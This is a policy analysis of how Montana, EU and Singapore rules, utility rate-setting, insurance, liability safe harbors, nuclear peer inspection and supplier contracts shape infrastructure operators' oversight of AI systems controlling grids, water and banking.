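The infrastructure bills before Congress in late 2026 would do little to fill this gap. The Water Cyber Shield Act and Crawford's water bill concern cybersecurity, while the Warner-Cruz telecommunications bill would create voluntary security standards. If the water bills lapse in January, their sponsors could expand them to cover AI errors as well as attacks before reintroducing them.

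Another proposal is to make AI itself a critical infrastructure sector. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, want the new sector to include AI models, the companies that develop and run them, data centers and specialized chips. CISA would be its sector agency. They argue that many other sectors now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread through several sectors at once.

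Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that at least the most advanced models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, but he saw practical obstacles to creating a separate AI sector. The space and cloud industries have also argued for their own sectors. Agencies would probably fight over which of them should lead it, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken prominent roles in AI policy. ANCHOR-CI already lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, which could bring in a major AI developer without creating a new sector.

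Designation would be an indirect way to oversee operators' use of AI. It would apply to the developer of a model, while a utility that connects the model to a substation would remain in the energy sector with the same duties as before. The utility could benefit if the developer shared warnings about faults in its models, but designation alone would not require the developer to share them. A warning would also be of limited use to a utility that could not run the substation without the AI.

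## Laws that put AI duties directly on operators

Montana, the European Union and Singapore have adopted binding rules that affect how infrastructure operators use AI or defend against it. Montana's law has applied since April 2025 but requires only a written policy. The EU's AI Act is much more demanding, but its duties for infrastructure do not begin until December 2027. Singapore's new rules are strict but mainly concern cyberattacks.

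### What Montana requires

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mostly limits how state and local governments can restrict computing, but it places one duty on operators. If a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, the operator must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework, such as NIST's.

The list of facilities in the Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) includes power plants, substations, electrical control centers, water treatment plants, phone switching offices and broadband lines, but not banks.

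Under the act, an AI system is critical if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", but the act does not define that term. Switching off a transmission line would surely count, but slowing a battery's charging might not.

The act also excludes many tools. One exclusion covers technology that gives information or recommendations in natural language, if a use policy forbids it from generating unlawful content. A language model that advises control-room staff would probably be excluded, even if the staff always followed its advice. Another exclusion covers "networking" technologies, so a phone company could argue that it does not need a policy for an AI agent that reroutes calls.

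The operator must write the policy "after deploying the system", but the act sets no deadline. The codified version, the Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), keeps that wording. The operator does not have to send the policy to anyone. The act names no agency to check it and sets no penalty for failing to write one.

A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance. This avoids duplicate work, but the act does not specify that the federal plan must cover AI, so a utility might use an existing cybersecurity plan to comply.

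### What the first version required

The bill was stronger when Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced it in January 2025. Under the original text of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), an operator would have had to:

- be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time;
- consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause;
- review and test, every year, a policy that included a way to keep the facility running without the AI.

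Zolnikov then requested a committee amendment that replaced all three duties with the current one, as the Montana Legislature's marked-up text shows. The original version had no inspector or penalty either, but it required something an outsider could test with a drill. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the act as "requiring shutdowns", so a reader could easily think the shutdown duty survived.

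The amendment may also make it harder for Montana to adopt stronger rules later. Under the act, state and local restrictions on the lawful use of computing must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed returning infrastructure to human control as an example of such an interest, but the enacted version lists only the development of a risk management policy.

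These examples are not exhaustive, so a state regulator could still defend a manual fallback as necessary for public safety. But the act's definition of government actions includes any "condition" or "test" that restricts the use of computing, so a utility could challenge a rule requiring it to test AI before use.

### Other states and the federal effort to override them

The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states, repeats Montana's list of compelling interests. The *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a state House committee approved in amended form, would require risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. New Hampshire's version did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that South Dakota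 lawmakers considered a similar bill and that one in Idaho failed in committee.

Federal officials have meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and states have continued to pass AI laws. New York's rules for the largest AI developers take effect in January 2027, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

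A federal override of state AI rules is unlikely to target Montana's act, because the act requires little and mainly restrains regulators. An override would matter more for New York's order that utilities report their uses of AI, and for any tests or fallbacks that the state's commission later required. Supporters' argument that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules is weak when applied to a rule about running a local substation by hand.

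A state commission could reduce the legal risk by writing a rule that does not mention AI. The rule might require a utility to keep the power on for 12 hours after losing any automated control system. It would cover an AI agent but look more like ordinary regulation of electric service, which states have long controlled.

### When infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), an Irish law firm's summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission, gives three conditions for infrastructure. All three must apply:

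- The supplier intends the AI to be used as a safety component.
- The AI helps to manage or operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- A government has designated the operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER).

Under the third condition, the same product can be high-risk at one utility and not at another. A government makes the designation, rather than the operator.

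Whether the AI is a safety component is harder to decide. The draft guidelines give examples on each side of the line.

| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Finding anomalies in data on grid stability or load distribution | Forecasting demand, where other systems handle safety |
| Road traffic | Changing traffic lights in response to traffic | Advising on traffic flow without directly changing it |
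| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing center | Predicting the load on a network |

These examples only partly follow the distinction between advice and control. An AI pressure sensor in a water system is high-risk although it only detects a problem, while a robot that patrols a heating plant is not high-risk, because it can only detect problems.

The EU then changed the legal definition of a safety component through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. An AI system is now a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the failure test can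 cover systems that seem unrelated to safety.

An AI agent that relieves overloaded lines for a transmission company would probably be high-risk under the test based on failure, because a wrong command could damage equipment or black out a hospital. This would be true even though the supplier might call the agent an efficiency tool, since it helps the company carry more power on the same lines. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) includes AI for switching operations and grid stability among the systems covered.

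A blackout that damages no equipment is a less certain case. According to McCann FitzGerald, the criterion in the draft guidelines is direct protection of the infrastructure's physical integrity. The agent might cut off customers without damaging any lines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) will not settle the question, because they state that they are not binding and that only the EU's highest court can interpret the act authoritatively.

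The infrastructure category does not include banks. A separate category covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but it excludes fraud detection, so the high-risk duties usually would not apply to a bank's fraud model. Banks still have technology duties under DORA.

### What the supplier and the operator must do

The act places most of its duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data, document how it works, and make it suitably accurate and secure. It must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, then keep monitoring it after the sale.

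The operator must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people with the authority to intervene. It must watch how the system performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it seems dangerous. An operator that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

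This division suits small utilities, which could not test a supplier's model themselves. But the act does not specifically require operators to practice working with the AI switched off.

An operator can become a provider by changing what a system is for. If a utility bought a demand-forecasting tool and let it switch lines automatically, the utility might have to take on a provider's duties. The original supplier would normally have to help by sharing documents, known limitations and access for testing. Under the 2026 amendments, however, the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of general-purpose AI could put such a clause in every contract, so utilities should check for it before they build anything.

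The incident reporting rules also have a gap. A provider must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but a six-hour blackout is arguably not irreversible. Deaths, serious injuries and serious property damage are separate grounds for reporting, so the provider might still have to report any such harm the blackout caused.

### Can suppliers exempt themselves?

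An AI system in a high-risk category can be exempt from most of the duties if its provider decides that it poses no significant risk. The exemption only covers systems that do one of a few limited jobs, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, or preparing for a human assessment. Montana's act excludes AI used for almost the same jobs, but doesn't require anyone to record the decision.

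Under the EU law, the provider must document its assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it. The European Union's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database.

The Commission's 2025 amendment proposal lists a lighter registration burden for AI systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules among its aims. The EU's data protection authorities warned that dropping registration would encourage providers to claim the exemption when they should not. The final law kept registration, but providers no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or summarize why it is not high-risk. An authority can still request the full assessment, but it has less information for deciding which assessments to request.

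Both the European rules and the early grid rules let a company that would have to pay for compliance decide whether the rules apply. Under the early grid rules, most owners in the 2008 survey listed no critical assets. A European supplier, however, has to record its decision and can be fined for misclassifying a system to avoid its duties.

The exemption may also matter less for infrastructure than for other uses of AI. McCann FitzGerald expects it to have limited practical relevance there because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a narrow or preparatory task.

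The risk of underreporting is greater at an earlier step, when the supplier decides whether its product is a safety component at all. If the supplier concludes that it is not, the product never enters the high-risk category, so the supplier does not need the exemption and does not have to register the product or write the assessment. A supplier could describe a grid agent as an optimization tool, and the authorities might hear of it only after an accident.

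The supplier may not know whether its customer is a designated critical entity. Operators do not have to reveal this, though they can demand high-risk compliance when they buy a system. A utility that wanted a cheaper product could choose not to demand it. National authorities could look for such cases by asking designated operators to list all their AI, as New York did, and comparing the lists with suppliers' registrations.

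Some ways of staying outside the rules would improve safety. AI that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk if the existing safety systems work independently of it. An operator that keeps those systems has fewer duties and a backup. An inspector would still need to check that the systems were independent.

### The delay to December 2027

The infrastructure duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but less than a month before that date, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into certain regulated products begin in August 2028.

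The EU said it extended the deadline mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late and some countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the law. Without the standards, a supplier would not know which tests of accuracy or human control an authority would accept, and might pay for tests it later had to repeat. Baker Botts' *AI Regulatory Update For Energy* (2026) says the extension leaves the duties intact and warns that regulators may be less forgiving of companies that waste the extra time.

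The data protection authorities were concerned about postponing central safeguards while AI was changing so quickly. This concern is more serious for infrastructure because an AI system already on the market before December 2, 2027, does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A supplier that sells a single copy before that date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

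Under the exemption, a supplier could therefore sell one grid agent in November 2027 and identical ones to ten other utilities in 2029. This is reasonable for a simple device that its maker never changes, but less suitable for AI, because a supplier would have a reason to describe a new model as a minor update or to keep selling an outdated one. Delay was probably unavoidable once the standards were late, but the EU could have made it less harmful by setting a deadline for every older system that controls infrastructure to comply.

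### What NIS2 and CER already require

The delay does not affect European operators' duties under two directives from 2022. NIS2 covers cybersecurity, and CER covers keeping essential services running through any kind of disruption. Each country implements them through its own laws, and some have been late.

NIS2 applies mainly to medium-sized and large organizations in sectors that include energy, water, banking and communications. They must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, keep backups and plan for crises. Their boards must approve the security measures and can be held liable for violations. An organization must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month of that notice.

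CER requires designated critical entities to assess their risks, prepare for disruptions and plan their recovery. They must give a first notice of a significant disruption within 24 hours. Most of these duties do not apply to banks or digital infrastructure, which have their own rules.

These reporting duties could cover an AI failure that no attacker caused. CER defines an incident by its effect on an essential service, so a water utility might have to report that its own AI had shut down the pumps. But neither directive requires the utility to check the AI's accuracy before letting it control the pumps. The proposed US reporting rule probably would not cover such a shutdown.

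### Singapore's rules for boards and cloud suppliers

Singapore's Cybersecurity Act lets the government designate computer systems as critical and set binding codes for their owners. In July 2026 the government announced stricter requirements, about a year after it detected an espionage group's attack on the country's four main phone companies.

The code previously required at least one board member to understand cybersecurity risks. Lee (2026) reported in the Straits Times article *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* that the whole board will be accountable under the new version. The board must keep a written framework for cyber resilience and review it at least once a year. The framework must set out how much risk the company will accept and how it will recover from an attack.

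Shared responsibility makes it harder for directors to leave security to one specialist, but it can become vague. Fifteen directors could approve the same document without any of them asking whether the backups work. The code also requires a plan for cybersecurity exercises, which would give the board something more useful to examine.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) lists other changes, including oversight of ordinary systems that connect to critical ones and new tools for detecting intruders. Owners must also obtain the country's highest cybersecurity certification for their supporting business systems by the end of 2027.

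A separate code will cover critical systems in the cloud. Owners will have to ensure that their cloud suppliers have adequate safeguards, and will remain responsible if the suppliers do not. The agency worked with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on guides to meeting the code in each company's cloud. The guides should help owners that lack the bargaining power to negotiate special terms.

The agency planned to release both codes later in 2026. The Straits Times report gave the end of July as the start date for the stricter rules, but on August 27, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA to publish new Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Cloud Services* (2026) still described both codes as forthcoming.

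Singapore's rules respond mostly to attackers' use of AI. The agency is concerned that advanced models help attackers find weaknesses faster and strike more targets. If a power company runs its own AI agent in the cloud, the rules would help stop an outsider from taking over the agent, but would not require the company to test whether the agent makes good decisions.

### How the three compare

The table compares the three approaches on the seven duties. The EU column covers only high-risk systems, and the Singapore column includes longstanding duties under the Cybersecurity Act.

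| Duty | Montana | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Not required | Providers register each system with a national authority, but operators need no full list | Oversight of systems connected to critical ones, but no list of AI |
| Testing before use | Not required | Providers test the system before selling it | Security checks, but no test of an AI's decisions |
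| Human control with a fallback | Removed from the bill | A way to stop the AI and trained staff to oversee it, but no drill without it | Cyber exercises, which could include losing an AI system |
| Change control | Not required | A new assessment after a substantial change | Control of changes that affect security |
| Incident reporting | Not required | Providers report serious incidents, and operators must alert them | Owners report cyber incidents |
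| Supplier assurance | Not required | Providers supply instructions and information about the system's limits | Owners will have to check cloud suppliers' safeguards |
| Independent audit | Not required | Authorities can investigate, but providers can assess their own infrastructure AI before sale | Outside cybersecurity audits at least every two years |

A Montana operator might cover several of these duties in its policy because NIST's framework recommends them. But the operator only has to consider the framework, and could reasonably decide to follow very little of it.

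None of the three has yet produced good evidence that operators manage their own AI differently. In Montana, no agency collects the policies, so nobody knows how many operators have written one. Baker Botts, a law firm, advises energy companies to prepare for the EU rules by listing their AI and revising supplier contracts, but its advice doesn't show how many have done so. Singapore had already installed its detection tool on some critical systems before the July announcement, but the tool changes how owners watch for intruders rather than how they manage their AI. After the certification deadline at the end of 2027, Singapore's government will be able to publish the number certified, but the certificate covers the security of business systems, not the quality of an AI's decisions.

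## Rates, insurance, liability and contracts as ways to change operators' behavior

Regulators, insurers and customers can influence how an operator uses AI even where no rule covers that use. A commission can let a utility charge customers for a safeguard, an insurer can charge a careless company more, and a buyer can put conditions in a contract. The best-documented success is in nuclear power, where a powerful regulator also backed the industry's own efforts.

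### How a utility gets its money back

FERC or a state commission sets a regulated utility's rates to cover its approved costs and give investors a fair return. In simplified form:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the assets on which the utility may earn a return. A new substation goes into it and can earn money for shareholders for decades. Wages are mostly operating expenses, which the utility recovers dollar for dollar at best. Many AI oversight duties also create mostly operating expenses, because testing a model or practicing operations without it mainly takes staff time.

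In the earlier hypothetical example, a utility could spend $2 million a year on testing and a manual fallback but would save only $0.4 million itself, leaving it $1.6 million behind. If the commission added the $2 million to rates, the utility would come out $0.4 million ahead, which would reverse its decision. Customers would pay the $2 million, and expected losses to everyone outside the utility would fall by $3.6 million.

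Rates often stay fixed for several years. A utility that started testing its AI systems three years before its next rate case might therefore spend $6 million and never recover it, unless the commission let it record the cost and recover it later.

A bank with the same costs and savings would still lose $1.6 million a year. It could raise its fees, but its customers could then move to a bank that had skipped the testing. A mobile carrier has the same problem. The government can cover the cost itself, as it did when carriers removed Huawei equipment, or impose the same duty on every competitor so that none can undercut the others by skipping the work. In a competitive market, a binding duty may therefore help companies recover some of the cost through higher prices, much as a utility does through its rates.

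### FERC's incentive for voluntary spending

In 2021 Congress told FERC to reward utilities for voluntary spending on cybersecurity. FERC responded with Order No. 893, *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023). The order lets a utility add eligible expenses to its rate base, recover them over up to five years and earn a return in the meantime.

FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives* explains that the spending must materially improve security and must not already be required by a law or standard. FERC presumes that two kinds of spending improve security: taking part in an Energy Department program for sharing threat information, and monitoring traffic inside the utility's own networks. The utility has to prove that any other spending would improve security.

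No utility had applied for FERC's cybersecurity incentives by late September 2024, almost 15 months after the order creating them took effect, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024). The law firm's main explanation is that the reward was too small to justify the effort.

A calculation with invented numbers supports this. A utility spends $2 million on eligible services and recovers it in five equal yearly installments, with a 10 percent return on whatever it has not yet recovered. The balance starts at $2 million and falls by $400,000 a year, so the returns total $600,000. If financing the balance costs 8 percent a year, the utility spends $480,000 and keeps $120,000, which could be less than the legal fees for a contested case at FERC.

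FERC had proposed a second reward, an extra two percentage points on shareholders' return, but left it out of the final rule. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents city-owned utilities, Commissioner James Danly dissented, saying the rule did not follow Congress's instruction to encourage these investments. On the balances in the example, two more points would have added at most $120,000, so a bigger percentage alone might not have attracted many applicants.

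The design has other weaknesses. Companies that sell power at market prices would first have to set up cost-based rates and the accounting to support them, according to Morgan Lewis, even though losing their power plants to an attack could disturb the whole grid. For security technology, the incentive also excludes work that a utility had already been doing for more than three months when it applied, according to the rule's text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. A utility that started monitoring its networks earlier than that gets no incentive for continuing, though one that joined an eligible information-sharing program years ago can still claim the future costs of taking part.

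The incentive also ends when the spending becomes mandatory. FERC has since approved standards that require monitoring inside some protected networks, so some spending in one of the two favored categories will no longer qualify.

Order No. 893 would pay for little AI oversight because it covers only defenses against cybersecurity threats. Practicing for an attack on an AI controller might qualify, but checking a demand forecast's accuracy would not. Utilities might recover more under a mandatory grid standard, since federal law already lets transmission owners recover prudent costs of complying with reliability standards. For local lines, a state commission could approve the cost of a manual fallback on condition that the utility passes an unannounced drill.

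### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. No law required them to, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident influenced their decision. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025), every organization licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member ever since. INPO now has 22 members.

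INPO writes standards with the industry's help, and these often go beyond federal requirements. Its inspection teams include staff from other companies' plants. Each plant receives a confidential report and an overall numerical rating, and INPO later checks whether the plant has fixed the problems. If a company does not cooperate, INPO's chief executive can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never needed to do so by 2007, when its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* warned that suspension would make it harder for a company to get insurance.

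INPO's members have told it to share its reports with their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant. INPO states that its evaluations also affect members' insurance rates, but does not say by how much. NEIL covers essentially all US nuclear utilities' property, according to the ratings agency AM Best in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), so a company with a poor INPO rating would struggle to find an insurer that had not seen it.

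Plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of its possible output and shut down automatically six times a year. INPO reports that by 2007 the median was above 91 percent and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but these are its own figures, and federal regulators had also tightened their rules after the accident. Companies also had a commercial reason to improve, since a plant that shuts down less often sells more power. Peer inspection did not prevent every serious lapse. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid. INPO calls this a defining moment for the industry and blames it partly on a weak safety culture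 at the plant.

### Could other sectors copy it?

INPO is expensive per member. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or about $3 million for each of its 27 members at the time. It employed roughly 360 people, including staff on loan from the industry, and *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) gives almost the same number today. NERC's registry lists more than 1,800 companies and public bodies, and the United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems. Most of these organizations could not afford dues close to INPO's, and an inspector could not get to know them all.

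Nuclear companies also have an unusually strong interest in one another's safety. An accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires reactor owners to help pay for a serious accident at someone else's plant once that plant's insurance runs out. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger, argues that Three Mile Island made companies realize they were in effect each other's insurers.

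Plants also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order them to shut down. INPO keeps its ratings separate from NRC inspections, but if it learns of a violation that a company should have reported, it makes sure the NRC finds out. INPO has always had the NRC behind it, so its example doesn't show that peer inspection would work alone, even if its experienced inspectors are far better than the NRC's, as Devanney believes.

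Banks may come closest to these conditions. They all pay into a federal deposit insurance fund, their premiums depend partly on examiners' ratings, and large banks had to help refill the fund after Silicon Valley Bank failed. But an AI agent that wrongly freezes customers' accounts rarely threatens the fund, so premiums would do little to prevent it.

The three national mobile carriers are few enough to inspect one another, but they compete for customers, and one carrier's outage may bring business to the other two. A narrower form of mutual inspection might suit the handful of organizations that run regional transmission grids, which do not compete for customers as carriers do. They could lend each other engineers to test AI tools in their control rooms.

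### Lawsuits and legal safe harbors

A lawsuit can make an operator pay for harm to other people, the cost missing from the utility's accounts in the $2 million example. But this threat is often weak for blackouts, because the terms of service that commissions approve commonly protect a utility from outage claims unless it was grossly negligent.

An operator can sometimes avoid liability even for gross negligence. In 1985 New York's highest court rejected a claim against Consolidated Edison by a tenant who had fallen on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout, because the utility's customer for the stairs and hallways was the landlord. The court feared that a wider duty would expose the utility to claims from millions of people.

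Where operators do fear lawsuits, a state can offer them a safe harbor, legal protection for companies that have taken specified steps. California did something similar for wildfires. Courts there can hold electric utilities responsible for fires their equipment starts even if they were not negligent, and Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after several devastating fires. That year the state set up a fund to help pay claims. When regulators decide whether a utility must repay the fund, they presume it acted reasonably if it had a valid state safety certificate. To get the certificate, a utility needs a fire-prevention plan, a safety committee on its board and executive pay linked to safety.

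All three of California's large investor-owned utilities joined the fund, so companies will accept demanding conditions when refusing could bankrupt them. But the certificate depends heavily on a company's plans and management. Southern California Edison held one in January 2025, when the Eaton fire, which its equipment may have started, destroyed thousands of buildings near Los Angeles.

The safe harbors that refer to NIST's frameworks offer operators much less. Ohio's protects companies only from lawsuits over data breaches. A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided it substantially follows NIST's AI framework or a similar one. The law mostly prohibits deliberate misuse of AI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. It would not protect a utility from customers' lawsuits over a blackout,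 so it gives utilities little reason to adopt the framework.

Clinton, whose industry group favors incentives over mandates, wants a broader federal safe harbor for companies that develop or use AI and adopt recognized standards for security and adversarial testing. He calls legal protection "the strongest behavioral lever". His proposal is modeled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits lawsuits against sellers of approved antiterrorism products after an attack.

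Liability protection for companies that follow an oversight framework could appeal to AI developers, who face lawsuits over many uses of their products. It would offer less to an electric utility that is already protected from most blackout claims. It could also leave injured people without compensation if a company followed a loosely worded framework while running a dangerous system. Congress could reduce that risk by protecting only operators that pass an independent test.

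### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a safeguard. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to use two-factor authentication. A customer could see the cost of refusing in its next quote, without waiting for an inspection.

In *Underwriting the state*, the commentator mablong argues that insurers already regulate Australia's critical infrastructure more closely than the government does, and that decisions in London, Munich and Zurich affect which AI systems operators in Australia can use. Mablong draws on the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, who wrote in 2012 that insurers can set safety standards better than the state because they see so many claims. Insurers have less of this advantage with AI that controls equipment, because there have been few claims to learn from.

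In late 2025, several large insurers in the United States, including AIG, asked state regulators for permission to use policies that exclude AI. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage. The wording is optional, so its availability does not show how many operators have lost coverage. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors.

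An insurance policy that excludes an AI agent's mistakes gives a utility more reason to test the agent, because the utility would have to pay for those mistakes itself. But the insurer then has no reason to ask about the tests, and a small utility may not notice the exclusion until it makes a claim.

Insurers also worry about many customers failing at once. If 1,000 utilities each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million loss, the expected total is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the actual total will usually fall between about $40 million and $160 million, and an insurer can plan for that. If all 1,000 use the same model and any failure hits them all at once, the expected total is still $100 million, but the insurer faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 billion.

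Clinton proposes a government backstop for such losses, alongside private insurance. It would make coverage easier to find but could weaken the pressure on operators to avoid all relying on the same model. The government could require a tested fallback as a condition of coverage, much as NEIL reviews INPO's reports when it insures nuclear plants.

### Conditions on federal money

A federal agency can set conditions on what it buys even if it has no power to regulate the seller. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to seek contract terms that prevent dependence on one AI supplier and require notice before a supplier adds new AI features. Clinton also proposes that the government buy AI only from companies that follow recognized practices, including NIST's AI framework.

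Federal contract requirements work best on companies that compete for federal business, such as carriers and AI suppliers. A supplier that builds a notification system for the government could also offer it to utilities at little extra cost. Contract requirements work poorly on electric utilities themselves, because a military base usually cannot switch to another local power company.

Grants can reach operators more directly. The Commerce Department's 2022 rules for a $42.45 billion broadband program required companies building networks with the money to have plans for managing cybersecurity and supplier risks. Grants could similarly require an AI inventory or a manual fallback. But operators that do not want the money can ignore such conditions, and the agency has less influence after the last payment.

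### What an operator could demand from its AI supplier

An operator can use contract terms to get information that no agency makes the supplier disclose. These terms would matter most for the utility's cloud-hosted agent and the bank's payments agent.

| Term | What the contract might say | What it would help prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | The supplier gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old version running until the operator has tested the new one | A different model taking over a control task overnight |
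| Test results | The supplier provides error rates for conditions like the operator's, with known failures | An operator relying on general claims of accuracy |
| Incident notice | The supplier warns the operator within 24 hours if the same model fails dangerously elsewhere | One fault spreading to many operators |
| Exit rights | The supplier gives a year's notice before withdrawing the model, returns the operator's data and helps with the move | An operator being unable to leave a supplier |

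NERC's supply-chain standard already requires utilities' purchasing plans for the more important grid systems to address how suppliers notify them of security incidents and known flaws. But the requirement to carry out the plan doesn't cover the actual contract terms or whether the supplier keeps to them. A utility can therefore comply by asking for these notices, even if the supplier refuses to promise them.

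Even a good contract leaves some risks. Suppliers usually cap their liability, and the customers who lose power are not parties to the contract. A supplier that goes bankrupt may not be able to give a year's notice.

### Do small operators have any bargaining power?

Small utilities usually have little bargaining power over AI companies. A rural cooperative that pays $50,000 a year to an AI company with $20 billion in revenue provides 0.00025 percent of that revenue, and 400 such cooperatives buying together would provide only 0.1 percent. The company might agree to offer the group a standard set of terms for utilities, but it probably wouldn't keep an old model running for them.

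Small operators may have more bargaining power with the companies that sell them finished products than with AI companies. A maker of control-room software depends on utilities for its business and buys far more from the AI company than any cooperative could. The cooperative could make the software maker responsible for testing each new model. Many small banks likewise get their main computer systems from a few specialized companies, though this can leave a bank with little choice when its contract comes up for renewal.

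Federal guidance from 2023 advises a bank that has limited negotiating power with a supplier to understand the resulting risks and consider alternatives, such as another supplier. This is sensible when another supplier is available. Regulators can also examine some bank suppliers directly, which can help where the contract does not, but they have no equivalent power over utilities' suppliers.

Lawmakers can also mandate the contract terms. The European Union's DORA requires financial firms' contracts for important technology services to include rights to inspect the supplier, help after incidents, and a transition period when the contract ends. A small bank does not have to negotiate for these terms, because a supplier that refuses them cannot lawfully serve the bank's larger competitors in the EU either. FERC cannot directly regulate AI suppliers that merely sell to utilities, but it could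 direct NERC to write a standard that bars utilities from using an AI agent for real-time control unless the supplier's contract includes such terms.

### The Carnegie paper and the case for acting early

The Carnegie Endowment published *Load-Bearing*, by Pendleton and colleagues, on December 3, 2026, after a year of research. The paper takes established practices for reducing the risks of new technology and applies them to AI in infrastructure. It makes recommendations to federal and state governments, companies and nongovernmental groups.

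The danger of becoming too dependent on AI to change course is one reason they give to act now. Another is that the AI industry has money and momentum. Hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment are on the way, so they think the buildup can bear the extra cost of making systems more resilient. They also see a precedent in cloud computing. In January 2024 they warned about how much information and how many systems depended on a handful of cloud companies, and several large outages have since shown what can go wrong.

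The argument about timing applies especially well to contracts. A utility choosing between two AI suppliers can reject one that will not disclose its test results, but it has much less leverage once its control room depends on the supplier it chose. Spending on a fallback is also easier to justify while the old equipment still works.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI gradually to replace human labor, leaving people fewer chances to step in. An exit clause can require a supplier to return a utility's data, but it cannot replace engineers who retired after the AI took over their work. A utility that wants to be able to leave its supplier would have to keep training new engineers, and a commission could let it recover the cost.
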